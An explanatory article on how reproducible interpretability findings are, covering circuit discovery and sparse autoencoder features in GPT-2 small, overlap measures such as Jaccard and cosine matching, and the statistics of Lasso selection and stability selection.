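# How reproducible are discovered circuits and sparse features across seeds, sparsity penalties and settings?

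## What are circuits and feature dictionaries, and what would it mean for them to be stable?

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain what a neural network does by examining its internal computations. Most of the work concerns transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, and most of the explanations take one of two forms. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections said to carry out one behaviour, such as making a verb agree with its subject. A feature dictionary is a list of directions in the network's internal activity, each of which ideally corresponds to one recognisable concept. In both cases, the researcher selects a small part of what is in the model and discards nearly everything else. The selection is reproducible if someone else who uses a different random seed, other prompts or an equally defensible setting selects the same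 things.

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes the hope behind much of this research that a complete list of a model's features might let people check safety properties, such as never lying. Such a check needs a list that does not depend on who compiled it.

### Circuits, patching and faithfulness

A transformer reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position. These components all read from a running sum called the residual stream and add their output to it. Because the stream is a sum, every component is connected to every later one, and each connection is called an edge. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov,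 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, the 12-layer model from 2019 that circuit researchers study most often. A circuit includes perhaps one or two per cent of them.

Researchers use patching to find out which edges matter. For example, GPT-2 small gives "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys on the cabinet", and the reverse after a corrupted version, "The key on the cabinet". They run the model on the first phrase but replace the value that one edge carries with its value from the second. The edge's score is how much this replacement changes the model's preference for "are" over "is". Some researchers instead substitute the edge's average value over many inputs.

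A discovery method computes or approximates this score for every edge, averages it over a set of prompts, and applies a rule to select which edges to keep. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, write the resulting circuit as C = A({Ŝ(e)}, Λ), where Ŝ(e) is the average score of edge e, A is the selection rule and Λ is the rule's settings. The circuit therefore depends on the prompts, the rule and its settings as well as on the model.

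The standard test of a circuit is its faithfulness, which is how much of the behaviour survives when you patch every edge outside the circuit at once. If the full model scores b on clean inputs and b′ on corrupted ones, a circuit that scores m has a normalised faithfulness of (m − b′)/(b − b′). For subject–verb agreement, the score is the probability of verbs that agree minus the probability of verbs that do not. GPT-2 small scores 0.16 on clean inputs and −0.16 on corrupted ones, so a circuit that scored 0.12 would have a normalised faithfulness of 0.28/0.32, or 0.875.

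### Two tasks: indirect object identification and Greater-Than

Studies of reproducibility return again and again to two small tasks, largely because both have published, hand-built circuits in GPT-2 small to compare against.

In indirect object identification (IOI), the model reads a sentence that introduces Mary and John and breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They measured performance by the logit difference, the model's raw score for the right name minus its raw score for the wrong one, which averaged 3.56. Their circuit contains 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output.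 When the researchers replaced the attention heads outside the circuit with their average activations and left the MLPs untouched, the logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87 per cent of the full model's performance. To their surprise, removing all the name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5 per cent, because backup heads that had previously done little now copied the name. Such redundancy causes problems for any method that tests components one at a time.

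The Greater-Than task comes from *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023). Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model should favour two-digit endings above 32. The score is the total probability of valid endings minus that of invalid ones, and GPT-2 small scores 81.7 per cent. The corrupted prompts change the start year's last two digits to 01, which leads the model to favour endings that are too early for the original sentence. In the circuit, a few attention heads attend to the start year, and the MLPs of the last four layers raise the probability of later years. When the circuit receives the original prompts and the rest of the model receives the 01 prompts, the circuit keeps 89.5 per cent of the original performance. When the inputs are swapped, the score falls to −36.6 per cent.

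The prompts for both tasks come from templates, so researchers can easily generate new ones for repeated measurements. But the tasks are narrow, and GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards.

### Sparse autoencoders

Individual neurons are often poor units of explanation, since one neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that looks for better units. It takes an activation vector h from one place in the model and rewrites it as a sum of a few learned directions:

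h ≈ Dz, with most entries of z equal to zero.

The columns of D are the directions, and the entries of z measure how strongly each is active. A feature is a direction together with its activation, and D is the dictionary. Paulo and Belrose describe one feature that is active on adverbs of frequency, such as "often" and "sometimes", and another that is active on percent signs that follow a number.

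Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty, ‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute activations and a larger λ leaves fewer features active. Other designs replace the penalty with a rule that keeps only the k largest activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that k is commonly between 32 and 150, in dictionaries of tens of thousands of features. The survey also sets a stricter standard for calling a direction a "feature". The direction should predict a concept and have a causal effect on the behaviour that goes with it, but an SAE's training objective doesn't guarantee either property.

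### What can change between two runs

When two researchers analyse the same trained model, the most obvious difference between their analyses is the sample of prompts. A researcher who scored edges on 1,000 IOI sentences could have drawn a different 1,000. The bootstrap imitates this by drawing a new dataset from the old one with replacement, so that some prompts appear more than once and others drop out. Méloux and colleagues test the effect of wording separately, by paraphrasing the prompts. A circuit that changes with the wording is not necessarily a mistake, since the model may process two phrasings differently.

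Random initialisation affects only methods that learn by gradual adjustment from a random start. These include SAEs and circuit methods that train a mask, a set of adjustable weights that switch edges on or off. Methods that score edges by a fixed formula don't have this source of randomness. Results also depend on the sparsity penalty or threshold, which determines whether a circuit keeps 200 edges or 500, or how many features may be active at once.

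The remaining analysis choices are whether to patch in a twin's value or an average, whether to take the mean or the median over prompts, and whether to use exact patching or a faster gradient estimate. Each seems harmless, so they are easy to overlook. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) calls one complete set of such choices a specification. Its 7,561 specifications produced 3,218 distinct circuits.

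Papers blur some of these distinctions by using "seed" for different things. In *CircuitSteer* (2026), a method that uses circuits of SAE features to alter a model's behaviour, the seed determines which example texts are analysed. In Paulo and Belrose's work, it sets the SAE's starting weights, while the training data and their order stay the same. One experiment in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) uses three seeds: one for training the model, one for choosing prompts and one for extracting the circuit. Readers therefore need to know what the seed controls to interpret a claim that a result is "stable across seeds".

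Retraining the model itself is a different case, because the two researchers are no longer describing the same network. Two separately trained models may work differently, and an accurate method should show that. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) measured such differences in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*. They trained GPT-style models from scratch in 26 configurations, with 50 runs per configuration for models with two, four or eight layers and five for 12-layer models. For each attention head in one model, they found the head in the same layer of each sister model with the most similar attention pattern over 100 prompts, then averaged the similarity across sister models. In an eight-layer model, the average across heads was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth.

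In deeper models, the middle layers were generally the least stable. Training with AdamW, an optimiser that limits weight growth, made the heads of deeper models more alike with almost no loss in prediction quality. Bali and colleagues also found the residual stream more stable than the heads that feed it, but they used a different similarity index for the stream, so the size of the gap is hard to judge. Taking the best match also somewhat inflates the heads' similarity, since the closest of eight candidates will look fairly similar even by chance. The pattern fits Barez and colleagues' claim that there is better evidence that separately trained models learn the same algorithms than that they learn the same internal representations.

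### Measuring agreement between circuits

The usual measure for two sets of edges is the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both sets divided by the number in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

Jaccard similarity runs from 0 for disjoint sets to 1 for identical ones. Two circuits of 100 edges that share 50 have 150 distinct edges between them, so they score 50/150, or 0.33, although each contains half of the other. To reach 0.8, two circuits of equal size must share 89 per cent of their edges.

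A raw score means little without a chance baseline. Pick k edges at random out of E, then do it again. Each edge of the first set has probability k/E of turning up in the second, so the expected intersection is k²/E and the expected union 2k − k²/E. Dividing one by the other gives

k / (2E − k).

This formula approximates the average of the ratio by the ratio of the averages. *LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages* (2026) makes the same approximation for sets of model parameters, on the grounds that the sizes of random intersections and unions barely vary in a large pool. For GPT-2 small, the formula gives a chance overlap of 0.0031 for circuits of 200 edges and 0.008 for circuits of 500. These values are so low that circuits can easily exceed them while sharing few edges. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, the observed overlap is about 45 times chance, yet the median pair of circuits shares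 only 4 per cent of its edges.

When the pool of candidates is small, however, even random selections overlap heavily. Two random sets of ten from the same twelve candidates have a Jaccard score of about 0.71. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* reports scores of 0.78 to 0.80 when the extraction is repeated on the same model, only slightly above the 0.75 to 0.77 for random sets of matching size at the sparsest model checkpoint. Agreement in the ranking of the connections, which a small pool does not inflate in this way, was more clearly above chance.

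The Jaccard index also cannot exceed the size of the smaller set divided by the size of the larger. A 10-edge circuit that lies wholly inside a 1,000-edge one scores 0.01, the same as two circuits with almost nothing in common. This matters whenever the circuits being compared were found at different sparsity thresholds. The overlap coefficient divides the intersection by the size of the smaller set, so it would give 1 here. *When Stability Fails* (2026), a study of language models that select genes, reports both measures for this reason. But the overlap coefficient would also give 1 for any circuit compared with the whole model, since the model contains every circuit. Interpreting either measure therefore requires knowing the sizes of both sets.

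Scores also aren't comparable when they count different units, such as nodes and edges. In their faithfulness study, Hanna and colleagues compared circuits for different tasks. Every pair had a Jaccard index of at least about 0.25 when they counted nodes (heads and MLPs), but often only 0.05 to 0.15 when they counted edges.

### Matching features between dictionaries

Dictionaries require an extra step. Before counting the features two dictionaries share, one has to decide which feature in one corresponds to which feature in the other, because the features come in no particular order. Shuffling an SAE's features doesn't change what it computes, but feature 12 in the original may become feature 300 in the shuffled copy.

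The standard measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. The simplest procedure matches each feature in the first dictionary to its nearest neighbour in the second, so several features can share the same neighbour. The Hungarian algorithm instead finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. For example, if features A1 and A2 have similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 to B1, but only 0.1 and 0.3 to B2, nearest-neighbour matching pairs both with B1 and counts both as found again. One-to-one matching pairs A1 with B1 and leaves A2 with B2 at 0.3, so A2 counts as missing. One-to-one matching therefore penalises a dictionary that uses two features where the other uses one.

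Paulo and Belrose match features between two SAEs twice, once by their encoder vectors (which detect the feature) and once by their decoder vectors (which write it back). They call a feature shared if it has the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (an angle of about 45 degrees or less) in each. They chose this cutoff after looking at the data, because it separates the two clusters that the similarities formed, one of close counterparts and one of unrelated leftovers. By that rule, 42 per cent of features were shared between two SAEs of 32,768 features that differed only in initialisation. Nearest-neighbour matching gave essentially the same fraction.

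Chance matches are a minor concern. Two random directions in a space of 768 dimensions, the width of the model used, typically have an absolute cosine similarity of about 0.04, and the best of 32,768 random candidates would reach only about 0.16. The choice of cutoff is a bigger concern, particularly when other researchers apply it to dictionaries whose similarities do not fall into two clusters, because moving it slightly could then change the headline percentage a good deal.

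### Agreement and correctness

A reproducible result can still be wrong. A method that scores edges by formula will return the same circuit every time from the same prompts and settings, even if the method is flawed. A reproducible circuit can also reflect something other than the behaviour being studied. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits for different tasks in Google's Gemma-2 models. At the level of whole components, one common method gave circuits that overlapped by 0.62 to 1.00, and the circuits for IOI and Boolean logic were identical. Such a circuit might well reappear on every rerun, but it can hardly explain IOI in particular.

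Disagreement between circuits is just as ambiguous. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical sub-circuits in parallel, either of which is enough to produce the behaviour. If two researchers each found a different one, both circuits would be faithful, but the Jaccard index between them would be 0. This is an example of non-identifiability, where several explanations fit the evidence equally well, even with unlimited data. Méloux and colleagues caution that unstable circuits are consistent with non-identifiability but do not prove it, because too few prompts or a crude approximation can also make circuits unstable.

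It therefore helps to distinguish structural agreement (the same edges or features) from functional agreement (the same effect on behaviour). In *CircuitSteer*, two draws of example texts gave circuits with an edge Jaccard of 0.77 for toxicity and 0.58 for sycophancy. The directions computed from those circuits to change the model's behaviour had cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97. This is functional agreement with only moderate structural agreement, but it comes from just two draws. It is also partly built into the method, which averages over many features, so the result barely depends on which edges were in the circuit.

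Two circuits can also overlap heavily yet differ in faithfulness. Hanna and colleagues used a fast gradient method to find circuits for the IOI task. The smallest one that contained at least 90 per cent of the nodes in the hand-built circuit had a faithfulness of 0 per cent. For subject–verb agreement, the same method produced circuits that overlapped heavily with those from exact patching but still performed badly, probably because they lacked a single edge, from the input to the first MLP.

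## When does a sparsity penalty select the right variables, and why does correlation break it?

Statisticians have worked out in some detail when a method that selects a few variables out of many will select the right ones. Most of this theory concerns the Lasso, a form of linear regression with a sparsity penalty. It applies most directly to SAEs, because once an SAE's dictionary is fixed, finding the best sparse activations for one vector is a Lasso problem with the dictionary's directions as the variables. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) therefore treats the encoder as a fast approximation to the Lasso. The theory applies less directly to most circuit methods, which don't solve a regression. But in a regression on simulated data we know the right variables, so we can distinguish a wrong selection from an unstable one.

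### The Lasso and its exact zeros

Linear regression models a response Y as a weighted sum of variables plus noise, Y = Xβ + ε. Call a variable true if its coefficient in β is not zero, and false otherwise. The Lasso estimates the coefficients from n observations by minimising

(1/2n)‖Y − Xβ‖² + λ‖β‖₁,

where the second term is the same sparsity penalty as in SAE training, known as the L1 penalty. This is the scaling in Wainwright (2006), *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity*. Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, leave out the factor 1/(2n), so the same penalty is 2n times larger in their notation.

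With a single variable of variance 1, the Lasso moves the ordinary estimate towards zero by λ, and sets it to exactly zero if it was smaller than λ. At λ = 0.5, an estimate of 2 becomes 1.5 and an estimate of 0.3 becomes 0. The zeros arise because the L1 penalty has the same slope, λ, however small the coefficient is. When the ordinary estimate is smaller than λ, moving the coefficient away from zero improves the fit by less than it adds to the penalty, so the coefficient stays at zero. Ridge regression uses a squared penalty, λβ², whose slope shrinks to zero as the coefficient does. At the same λ, it would turn 0.3 into 0.15, and it never sets a nonzero estimate to exactly zero.

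With several variables, selection depends on each variable's covariance with the residual, the part of Y that the current coefficients leave unexplained. In absolute value, this covariance equals λ for a selected variable and is at most λ for an unselected one.

### The irrepresentable condition

Zhao and Yu asked when the Lasso selects exactly the true variables, given plenty of data. Let S be the set of true variables and Σ the matrix of correlations. Their irrepresentable condition is that, for some margin η > 0 and every false variable j,

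|Σ_jS Σ_SS⁻¹ sign(β_S)| ≤ 1 − η.

You can check it by regressing the false variable on the true ones, flipping the sign of any coefficient whose true variable has a negative effect on Y, and adding up the coefficients. The absolute value of the total must be less than 1. Otherwise, the true variables can jointly "represent" the false one.

Zhao and Yu proved that, for a fixed number of variables, if the condition holds and a suitable penalty is chosen in advance, the probability of selecting the right variables with the right signs approaches 1 as the data grow. If the total exceeds 1 for some false variable, that probability does not approach 1, even if someone picks the best penalty for each dataset in hindsight.

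Whether the Lasso selects the right variables depends on the signs of the true coefficients as well as the correlations. In one of Zhao and Yu's simulations, with 1,000 observations, an irrelevant variable was two-thirds of X₁ plus two-thirds of X₂ plus some noise. With true coefficients of 2 and 3, the two weights, each given the sign of its coefficient, added up to 4/3, and the Lasso selected the irrelevant variable first and never dropped it. With coefficients of −2 and 3, they added up to 0, and the Lasso excluded the variable at a suitable penalty.

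Strong correlation does not always violate the condition. If every pair of variables has correlation 0.5 and ten of the variables are true, the total for each false variable is 0.91, just within the limit. Many weak correlations can also add up to a violation. Zhao and Yu generated 1,000 random correlation matrices of each size. With 256 variables, 32 of them true, only 19.5 per cent of the matrices met the condition, although two variables in such a matrix typically have a correlation of only about 0.06. When half of the 256 were true, none did. Real data have more structure than these matrices, so the percentages don't carry over, but large selections leave little room for correlation. The condition always holds if every correlation is below 1/(2q − 1) by some fixed factor, where q is the number of true variables. This bound is 0.33 for two true variables and about 0.05 for ten.

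The Lasso also needs enough data and large enough coefficients. For uncorrelated Gaussian variables, Wainwright found a sharp threshold at about

n = 2s log(p − s) + s + 1

observations, where s of the p variables are true. In large problems, the Lasso almost always recovers the true set above this number and almost never below it. To find 10 true variables among 1,000, one needs about 150 observations. With correlated variables, the number that guarantees success grows roughly as one over the square of the margin η, so halving the margin quadruples it. The smallest true coefficient must also be well above both the penalty and the noise, or the Lasso will remove it. Some minimum size is unavoidable for any method, as *Model Selection for High-Dimensional Regression under the Generalized Irrepresentability Condition* (2013) points out, because a coefficient much smaller than σ/√n (σ being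 the noise's standard deviation) looks just like noise even when the variables are uncorrelated.

When true variables make up a fixed share of all variables and the sample grows only in proportion to the total, the sample is too small to meet Wainwright's threshold, and the Lasso fails to select the right variables at any penalty. *False Discoveries Occur Early on the Lasso Path* (Su, Bogdan and Candès, 2017) shows that as the penalty is gradually lowered, false variables enter early, among the true ones, even if the variables are independent and the true effects are very strong. Shrinkage is again the cause. The part of the true effects that the Lasso has shrunk away stays in the residual, where it acts like noise, and some false variables correlate with it by chance.

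### An example with three variables

Suppose Y = X₁ + X₂, with unlimited data and no noise. X₁ and X₂ are uncorrelated, and a false variable, X₃, has a correlation of 0.6 with each of them. All three predictors have variance 1. Regressing X₃ on X₁ and X₂ gives coefficients of 0.6 and 0.6. Their sum is 1.2, which is greater than 1, so the irrepresentable condition fails.

The Lasso selects nothing when the penalty λ is large enough. X₁ and X₂ each have a covariance of 1 with Y, but X₃ is correlated with both, so its covariance with Y is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. As λ falls, X₃ therefore enters first, at λ = 1.2, with a coefficient of 1.2 − λ. The residual then has a covariance of 1 − 0.6(1.2 − λ) = 0.28 + 0.6λ with each of X₁ and X₂. This stays below λ until λ falls to 0.7, when both true variables enter. Below λ = 0.7, the coefficients of X₁ and X₂ are each 1 − (10/7)λ, and that of X₃ is (5/7)λ.

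| Penalty λ | Coefficients of X₁ and X₂ | Coefficient of X₃ | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0 | 0 | nothing |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.20 | X₃ only |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.50 | X₃ only |
| 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.25 | all three |
| 0.07 | 0.90 | 0.05 | all three |

With λ between 0.7 and 1.2, the Lasso selects only the false variable, X₃. With a smaller positive λ, it selects all three variables. It selects the true pair without X₃ only at λ = 0, where there is no penalty.

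To see why, suppose the Lasso selected only X₁ and X₂. It would shrink each coefficient to 1 − λ and leave λX₁ + λX₂ unexplained. X₃ has a covariance of 1.2λ with this remainder, which exceeds λ, so the Lasso must select X₃ too. If X₃'s correlations with the true variables were 0.4 instead of 0.6, the covariance would be 0.8λ, and the Lasso would select exactly the true pair at every penalty between 0 and 1. Zhao and Yu explain the general case the same way, saying that the Lasso shrinks the true coefficients too heavily and selects correlated false variables to compensate. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2009), in *Stability Selection*, simulated the same setup with noise, using 200 variables and 200 observations. When the correlation exceeded 0.5, the Lasso always included the false variable.

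The data are enough to identify the right variables here. If you tried every pair, you would find that X₁ and X₂ explain Y completely, while X₁ and X₃ leave 22 per cent of its variance unexplained. Exhaustive search does not need the irrepresentable condition, but it is impractical with more than a moderate number of variables. The Lasso's coefficients can be nearly right even when it selects the wrong variables, as in the last row of the table. *Lasso-type recovery of sparse representations for high-dimensional data* (2008) proves that the estimated coefficients can converge to the true ones when the irrepresentable condition fails.

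### Near-duplicate variables

Suppose there is one true variable, X₁, with a coefficient of 1, and a near-copy that has no effect of its own. Their correlation is 0.99. The irrepresentable condition holds because 0.99 is less than 1, so with unlimited data the Lasso can select X₁ alone.

In a small sample, however, noise can determine which of the two enters first. The copy's expected covariance with Y is only 0.01 lower than X₁'s. With 100 observations and noise of variance 1, the copy enters first in about 24 per cent of samples. Two researchers with separate samples would therefore select different first variables about 36 per cent of the time. With 1,000 observations, the copy would enter first in only about 1 per cent of samples.

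Selecting X₃ is a reproducible error, and more data makes it more certain. At a penalty of 1.0, researchers with large samples would all select X₃, so the Jaccard index would be 1 between their selections and 0 between each selection and the truth. The choice between near-copies, by contrast, is irreproducible. It is a milder mistake because the two variables carry almost the same information, and more data eventually resolves it. More data fails to help only when the copies are exact, because any way of dividing the coefficient between them gives the same fit and the same penalty, so their individual coefficients are non-identifiable.

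Rerunning an analysis on new samples can thus reveal that two variables are competing for the same place. It gives no warning about X₃.

### Can a sparse method be stable?

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor proved a theorem about the Lasso and duplicate variables in *Robust Regression and Lasso* (2008). Their later paper, *Sparse Algorithms Are Not Stable* (2012), makes the general claim that an algorithm cannot be both sparse and stable.

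They use a strict definition of stability. An algorithm has a uniform stability bound of βₙ if removing any one observation from any training set of n observations, then refitting, never changes the loss at any possible test point by more than βₙ. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n for ridge regression, but it doesn't shrink at all for the Lasso. The Lasso's bound is at least as large as the worst error that the Lasso can make, with half as many variables, on a test point whose response is 0.

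The proof takes the training set and the test point z that produce this worst error, and adds an exact copy of every variable. It then adds one observation with a response of 0, in which the original variables are all 0 and the copies have the values in z. The Lasso can put all its weight on the originals, which predict the added observation perfectly. Without that observation, the originals and the copies are interchangeable, so putting all the weight on the copies is equally optimal. Those coefficients make the worst possible error on the removed observation. Removing one observation can therefore change the loss on it from zero to the maximum, however many others there are.

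This argument assumes that the data can contain exact copies and that the Lasso breaks the tie by choosing them. The tie is not essential, because copies with a very slightly larger scale would incur a smaller penalty, and the loss would jump by almost as much. But the argument does depend on the duplication and on the definition's focus on the worst case over all datasets.

The theorem therefore doesn't rule out sparse methods that are stable on particular data. *On the Sample Complexity of Predictive Sparse Coding* (2012) proves that a small change in the dictionary changes the Lasso's solution only slightly if small groups of directions are far from redundant, the active coefficients are clearly above zero, and the unused directions are well short of entering the solution. Xu and colleagues' theorem also doesn't imply that the Lasso predicts badly on average. Their paper proves that its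 prediction error converges to that of the best linear predictor under suitable conditions.

The theorem also concerns loss rather than which variables are selected. Ridge regression is stable under the theorem's definition and selects the same variables every time, but only because it keeps all of them.

### The elastic net and the adaptive Lasso

The elastic net, which Zou and Hastie introduced in 2005, adds a squared penalty to the L1 penalty. In the notation of Wang, Mukherjee and colleagues (2020), in *High-dimensional regression in practice*, each coefficient costs

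λ(α|βⱼ| + (1 − α)βⱼ²).

Suppose that two identical variables have to share a total coefficient of 1. The L1 part is the same for every split, but the squared part is smallest when each gets 0.5, so the elastic net keeps both. Near-copies get similar coefficients too, which is called the grouping effect. If the elastic net selects two variables of correlation ρ with the same sign, subtracting their optimality conditions gives

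|β̂ᵢ − β̂ⱼ| ≤ √(2(1 − ρ)) · (‖Y‖/√n) / (2λ(1 − α)).

At a correlation of 0.99, the first factor is 0.14, and it falls to zero as the two variables become identical. So a rerun is more likely to return the whole group of correlated variables than an arbitrary member of it. The elastic net is also uniformly stable, with a bound of order 1/n, although it sets many coefficients to zero. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the proof relies on an algorithm that can put all the weight on one of two identical variables. The drawback is that the selection includes variables with no effect of their own.

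The elastic net doesn't solve the problem with X₃, because its squared penalty shrinks the coefficients of X₁ and X₂ further and leaves more of the signal for X₃ to fit. If only the true pair were in the model, the covariance between X₃ and the residual would be even larger than 1.2 times the L1 penalty.

The adaptive Lasso, which Zou proposed in 2006, reduces the shrinkage instead. It multiplies the penalty on each coefficient by 1/|β̃ⱼ|^γ, where β̃ⱼ is a first estimate of that coefficient, so variables with larger estimates get smaller penalties. If γ = 1 and the first estimates are those in the last row of the table (0.9 for X₁ and X₂, 0.05 for X₃), the penalties are 1.11λ for each true variable and 20λ for the false one. When only X₁ and X₂ are in the model, the covariance of X₃ with the residual is 1.33λ, far below the 20λ needed for X₃ to enter. The adaptive Lasso therefore selects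 exactly X₁ and X₂ for every λ between 0 and 0.9.

According to *Quasi-Likelihood and/or Robust Estimation in High Dimensions* (2012), the adaptive Lasso requires much less restrictive conditions than the irrepresentable condition, as does discarding small Lasso coefficients and refitting. But Meinshausen and Bühlmann object that two-stage methods have several settings to tune, with little guidance on how to tune them. The adaptive Lasso also depends on its first estimate, which is unreliable when two variables are nearly identical. In the example with a correlation of 0.99 and 100 observations, the ordinary regression coefficients have a standard error of about 0.7. Their true values are 1 and 0, so weights based on the estimates could easily favour the wrong variable.

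Wang, Mukherjee and colleagues compared seven methods in 2,394 simulated scenarios, all sparse linear models that suit these methods, and found that none was best in every scenario. The adaptive Lasso did well at finding as many true variables as possible when correlations were absent or very weak, and the elastic net did well when they were stronger. Chaudhry and colleagues combine these two penalties in an SAE, arguing that large dictionaries for language models necessarily violate the irrepresentable condition.

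### Why prediction error is a poor guide to the penalty

Researchers often choose λ by cross-validation. They fit the model on part of the data with each candidate λ, measure the prediction error on the rest, and keep the λ with the lowest error. This is sensible for prediction, but it tends to select too many variables.

In the three-variable example, the fit at λ = 0.07 includes X₃, but its prediction error is only about 0.5 per cent of the variance of Y. Lowering the penalty further reduces the error towards zero, but X₃ stays in the model throughout. A false variable with a tiny coefficient barely worsens predictions, so prediction error gives little reason to remove it.

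The same thing happens without any correlation. Suppose 10 of 1,000 uncorrelated variables have large effects and the other 990 have none. To exclude nearly all of the 990, the penalty must be about 3.7 times the standard error of a coefficient. But the penalty also shrinks the 10 true coefficients by that amount, which makes predictions worse. The penalty that minimises the expected prediction error is about 1.9 standard errors, and at that level about 50 of the 990 are selected by chance. Wang, Mukherjee and colleagues reach the same conclusion from asymptotic theory, in which consistent selection requires a larger penalty than consistent prediction.

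The review *Least angle and ℓ1 penalized regression* (2008) concludes that the Lasso tends to select the true variables along with some noise variables. It suggests using the Lasso to narrow down the candidates, then a second step to estimate the coefficients of the remaining variables and perhaps remove more of them.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested the Lasso on real measurements of 4,088 genes in 115 samples of a bacterium that produces vitamin B2. They left six genes related to vitamin production unchanged and shuffled the values of all the others across samples, keeping the correlations among the shuffled genes intact. Any shuffled gene that the Lasso selected was therefore a false positive. With the penalty chosen by cross-validation, the Lasso selected 14 shuffled genes. Other penalties did not solve the problem, because only three of the six unshuffled genes could be distinguished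 from the noise, and every model that contained all six also contained many shuffled genes. To address this, they repeated the selection on many random halves of the data.

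## What does stability selection guarantee?

Meinshausen and Bühlmann call this repetition "stability selection". It applies another selection method, called the base method, to each half-sample and keeps the variables selected on most of them. In the vitamin data, the four genes with the highest selection frequencies were all unshuffled, while the Lasso alone could separate only three from the noise. Stability selection also gives an upper bound on the expected number of false selections, which a single run of the Lasso does not.

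### The procedure

With the Lasso as the base method, the steps are as follows.

1. Choose a range of penalties, from one so large that the Lasso selects nothing down to some minimum.
2. Draw half of the observations at random, without replacement.
3. Run the Lasso on that half at each penalty in the range and record which variables it selects.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 100 times.
5. For each variable and each penalty, compute the selection frequency, which is the share of half-samples on which the Lasso selected that variable.
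6. Keep every variable whose selection frequency reaches a cutoff π at one or more of the penalties.

A variable that the Lasso selects on 93 of 100 half-samples at one penalty passes a cutoff of 0.9, even if the Lasso selects it on only 40 at a larger penalty. The final set doesn't have to match the Lasso's selection at any single penalty, so users don't need to find the one right value of λ.

The bootstrap gives very similar frequencies, but most of the proofs require half-samples because they split the data into two halves that share no observations.

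### The bound on false selections

Let V be the number of false variables that stability selection keeps. Meinshausen and Bühlmann proved that

E[V] ≤ q² / ((2π − 1)p),

where p is the number of candidate variables, π is the cutoff (which must exceed 0.5), and q is the average number of distinct variables that the base method selects on a half-sample across the whole range of penalties. E[V] is an average over datasets. If the bound is 1, there could still be five or more false selections in up to a fifth of datasets.

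The theorem assumes that the observations are independent draws from one distribution. It also assumes that the base method selects false variables exchangeably, meaning that swapping the labels of two false variables would not change any of the probabilities. Every false variable is then equally likely to be selected. Finally, it assumes that the base method is no worse than random guessing, so the ratio of true to false variables in its selections is, on average, at least the ratio among all the candidates.

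The proof starts with a single false variable, which under these assumptions the base method selects on a half-sample with probability at most q/p. Two halves with no observations in common are independent, so the method selects the variable on both with probability at most (q/p)². Suppose the variable has a selection frequency of at least 0.9. The method misses it on at most 10 per cent of halves, so at most 20 per cent of the splits into two halves contain a miss, and in at least 80 per cent the method selects it on both halves. For a cutoff of π, this share is at least 2π − 1 whenever the variable passes. The share's mean is at most (q/p)², so by Markov's inequality the variable passes the cutoff with probability at most (q/p)²/(2π − 1). Summing over at most p false variables gives the bound.

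You can also use the bound to choose the penalty without knowing how noisy the data are. You set the cutoff and the expected number of false selections you will accept, solve for q, and lower the penalty until the base method selects q variables. For a cutoff of 0.9 and at most one expected false selection, q is √(0.8p).

### An illustration with 32,491 edges

Suppose the candidates are the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small and the observations are prompts. With a cutoff of 0.9, the denominator is 0.8 × 32,491, or about 25,993. If a discovery method selects 161 edges on each half of the prompts, the bound is 161²/25,993, just under 1. If it selects 500 edges, the bound is about 9.6. Lowering the cutoff to 0.6 makes both bounds four times as large.

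The bound limits the number of false edges rather than their share of the circuit. If the method selects 500 edges per half-sample but only 40 pass the cutoff, 9.6 false edges would be about a quarter of the final circuit.

This is only an illustration, because circuits may not meet the assumptions. Edges are unlikely to be exchangeable, since an edge that carries large activations on almost any prompt is probably easier to select by mistake than one that carries small ones. Researchers also have no agreed definition of a false edge. If the prompts come from a template, the guarantee applies only to other prompts from the same template.

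### How the bound performs in practice

Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested the bound on two real datasets that probably violated exchangeability. They simulated the responses so that they knew the true variables. They set the bound at 2.5 false selections, and the average number stayed close to or below that. Stability selection found nearly as many true variables as the Lasso with a cross-validated penalty, and selected far fewer false ones.

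They also applied the method to the edges of a graph, although an edge meant a statistical dependence between two genes. They chose 160 genes, which gave 12,720 possible edges, and set the bound at 30. When they shuffled each gene's values independently to remove all true edges, stability selection returned very few edges or none.

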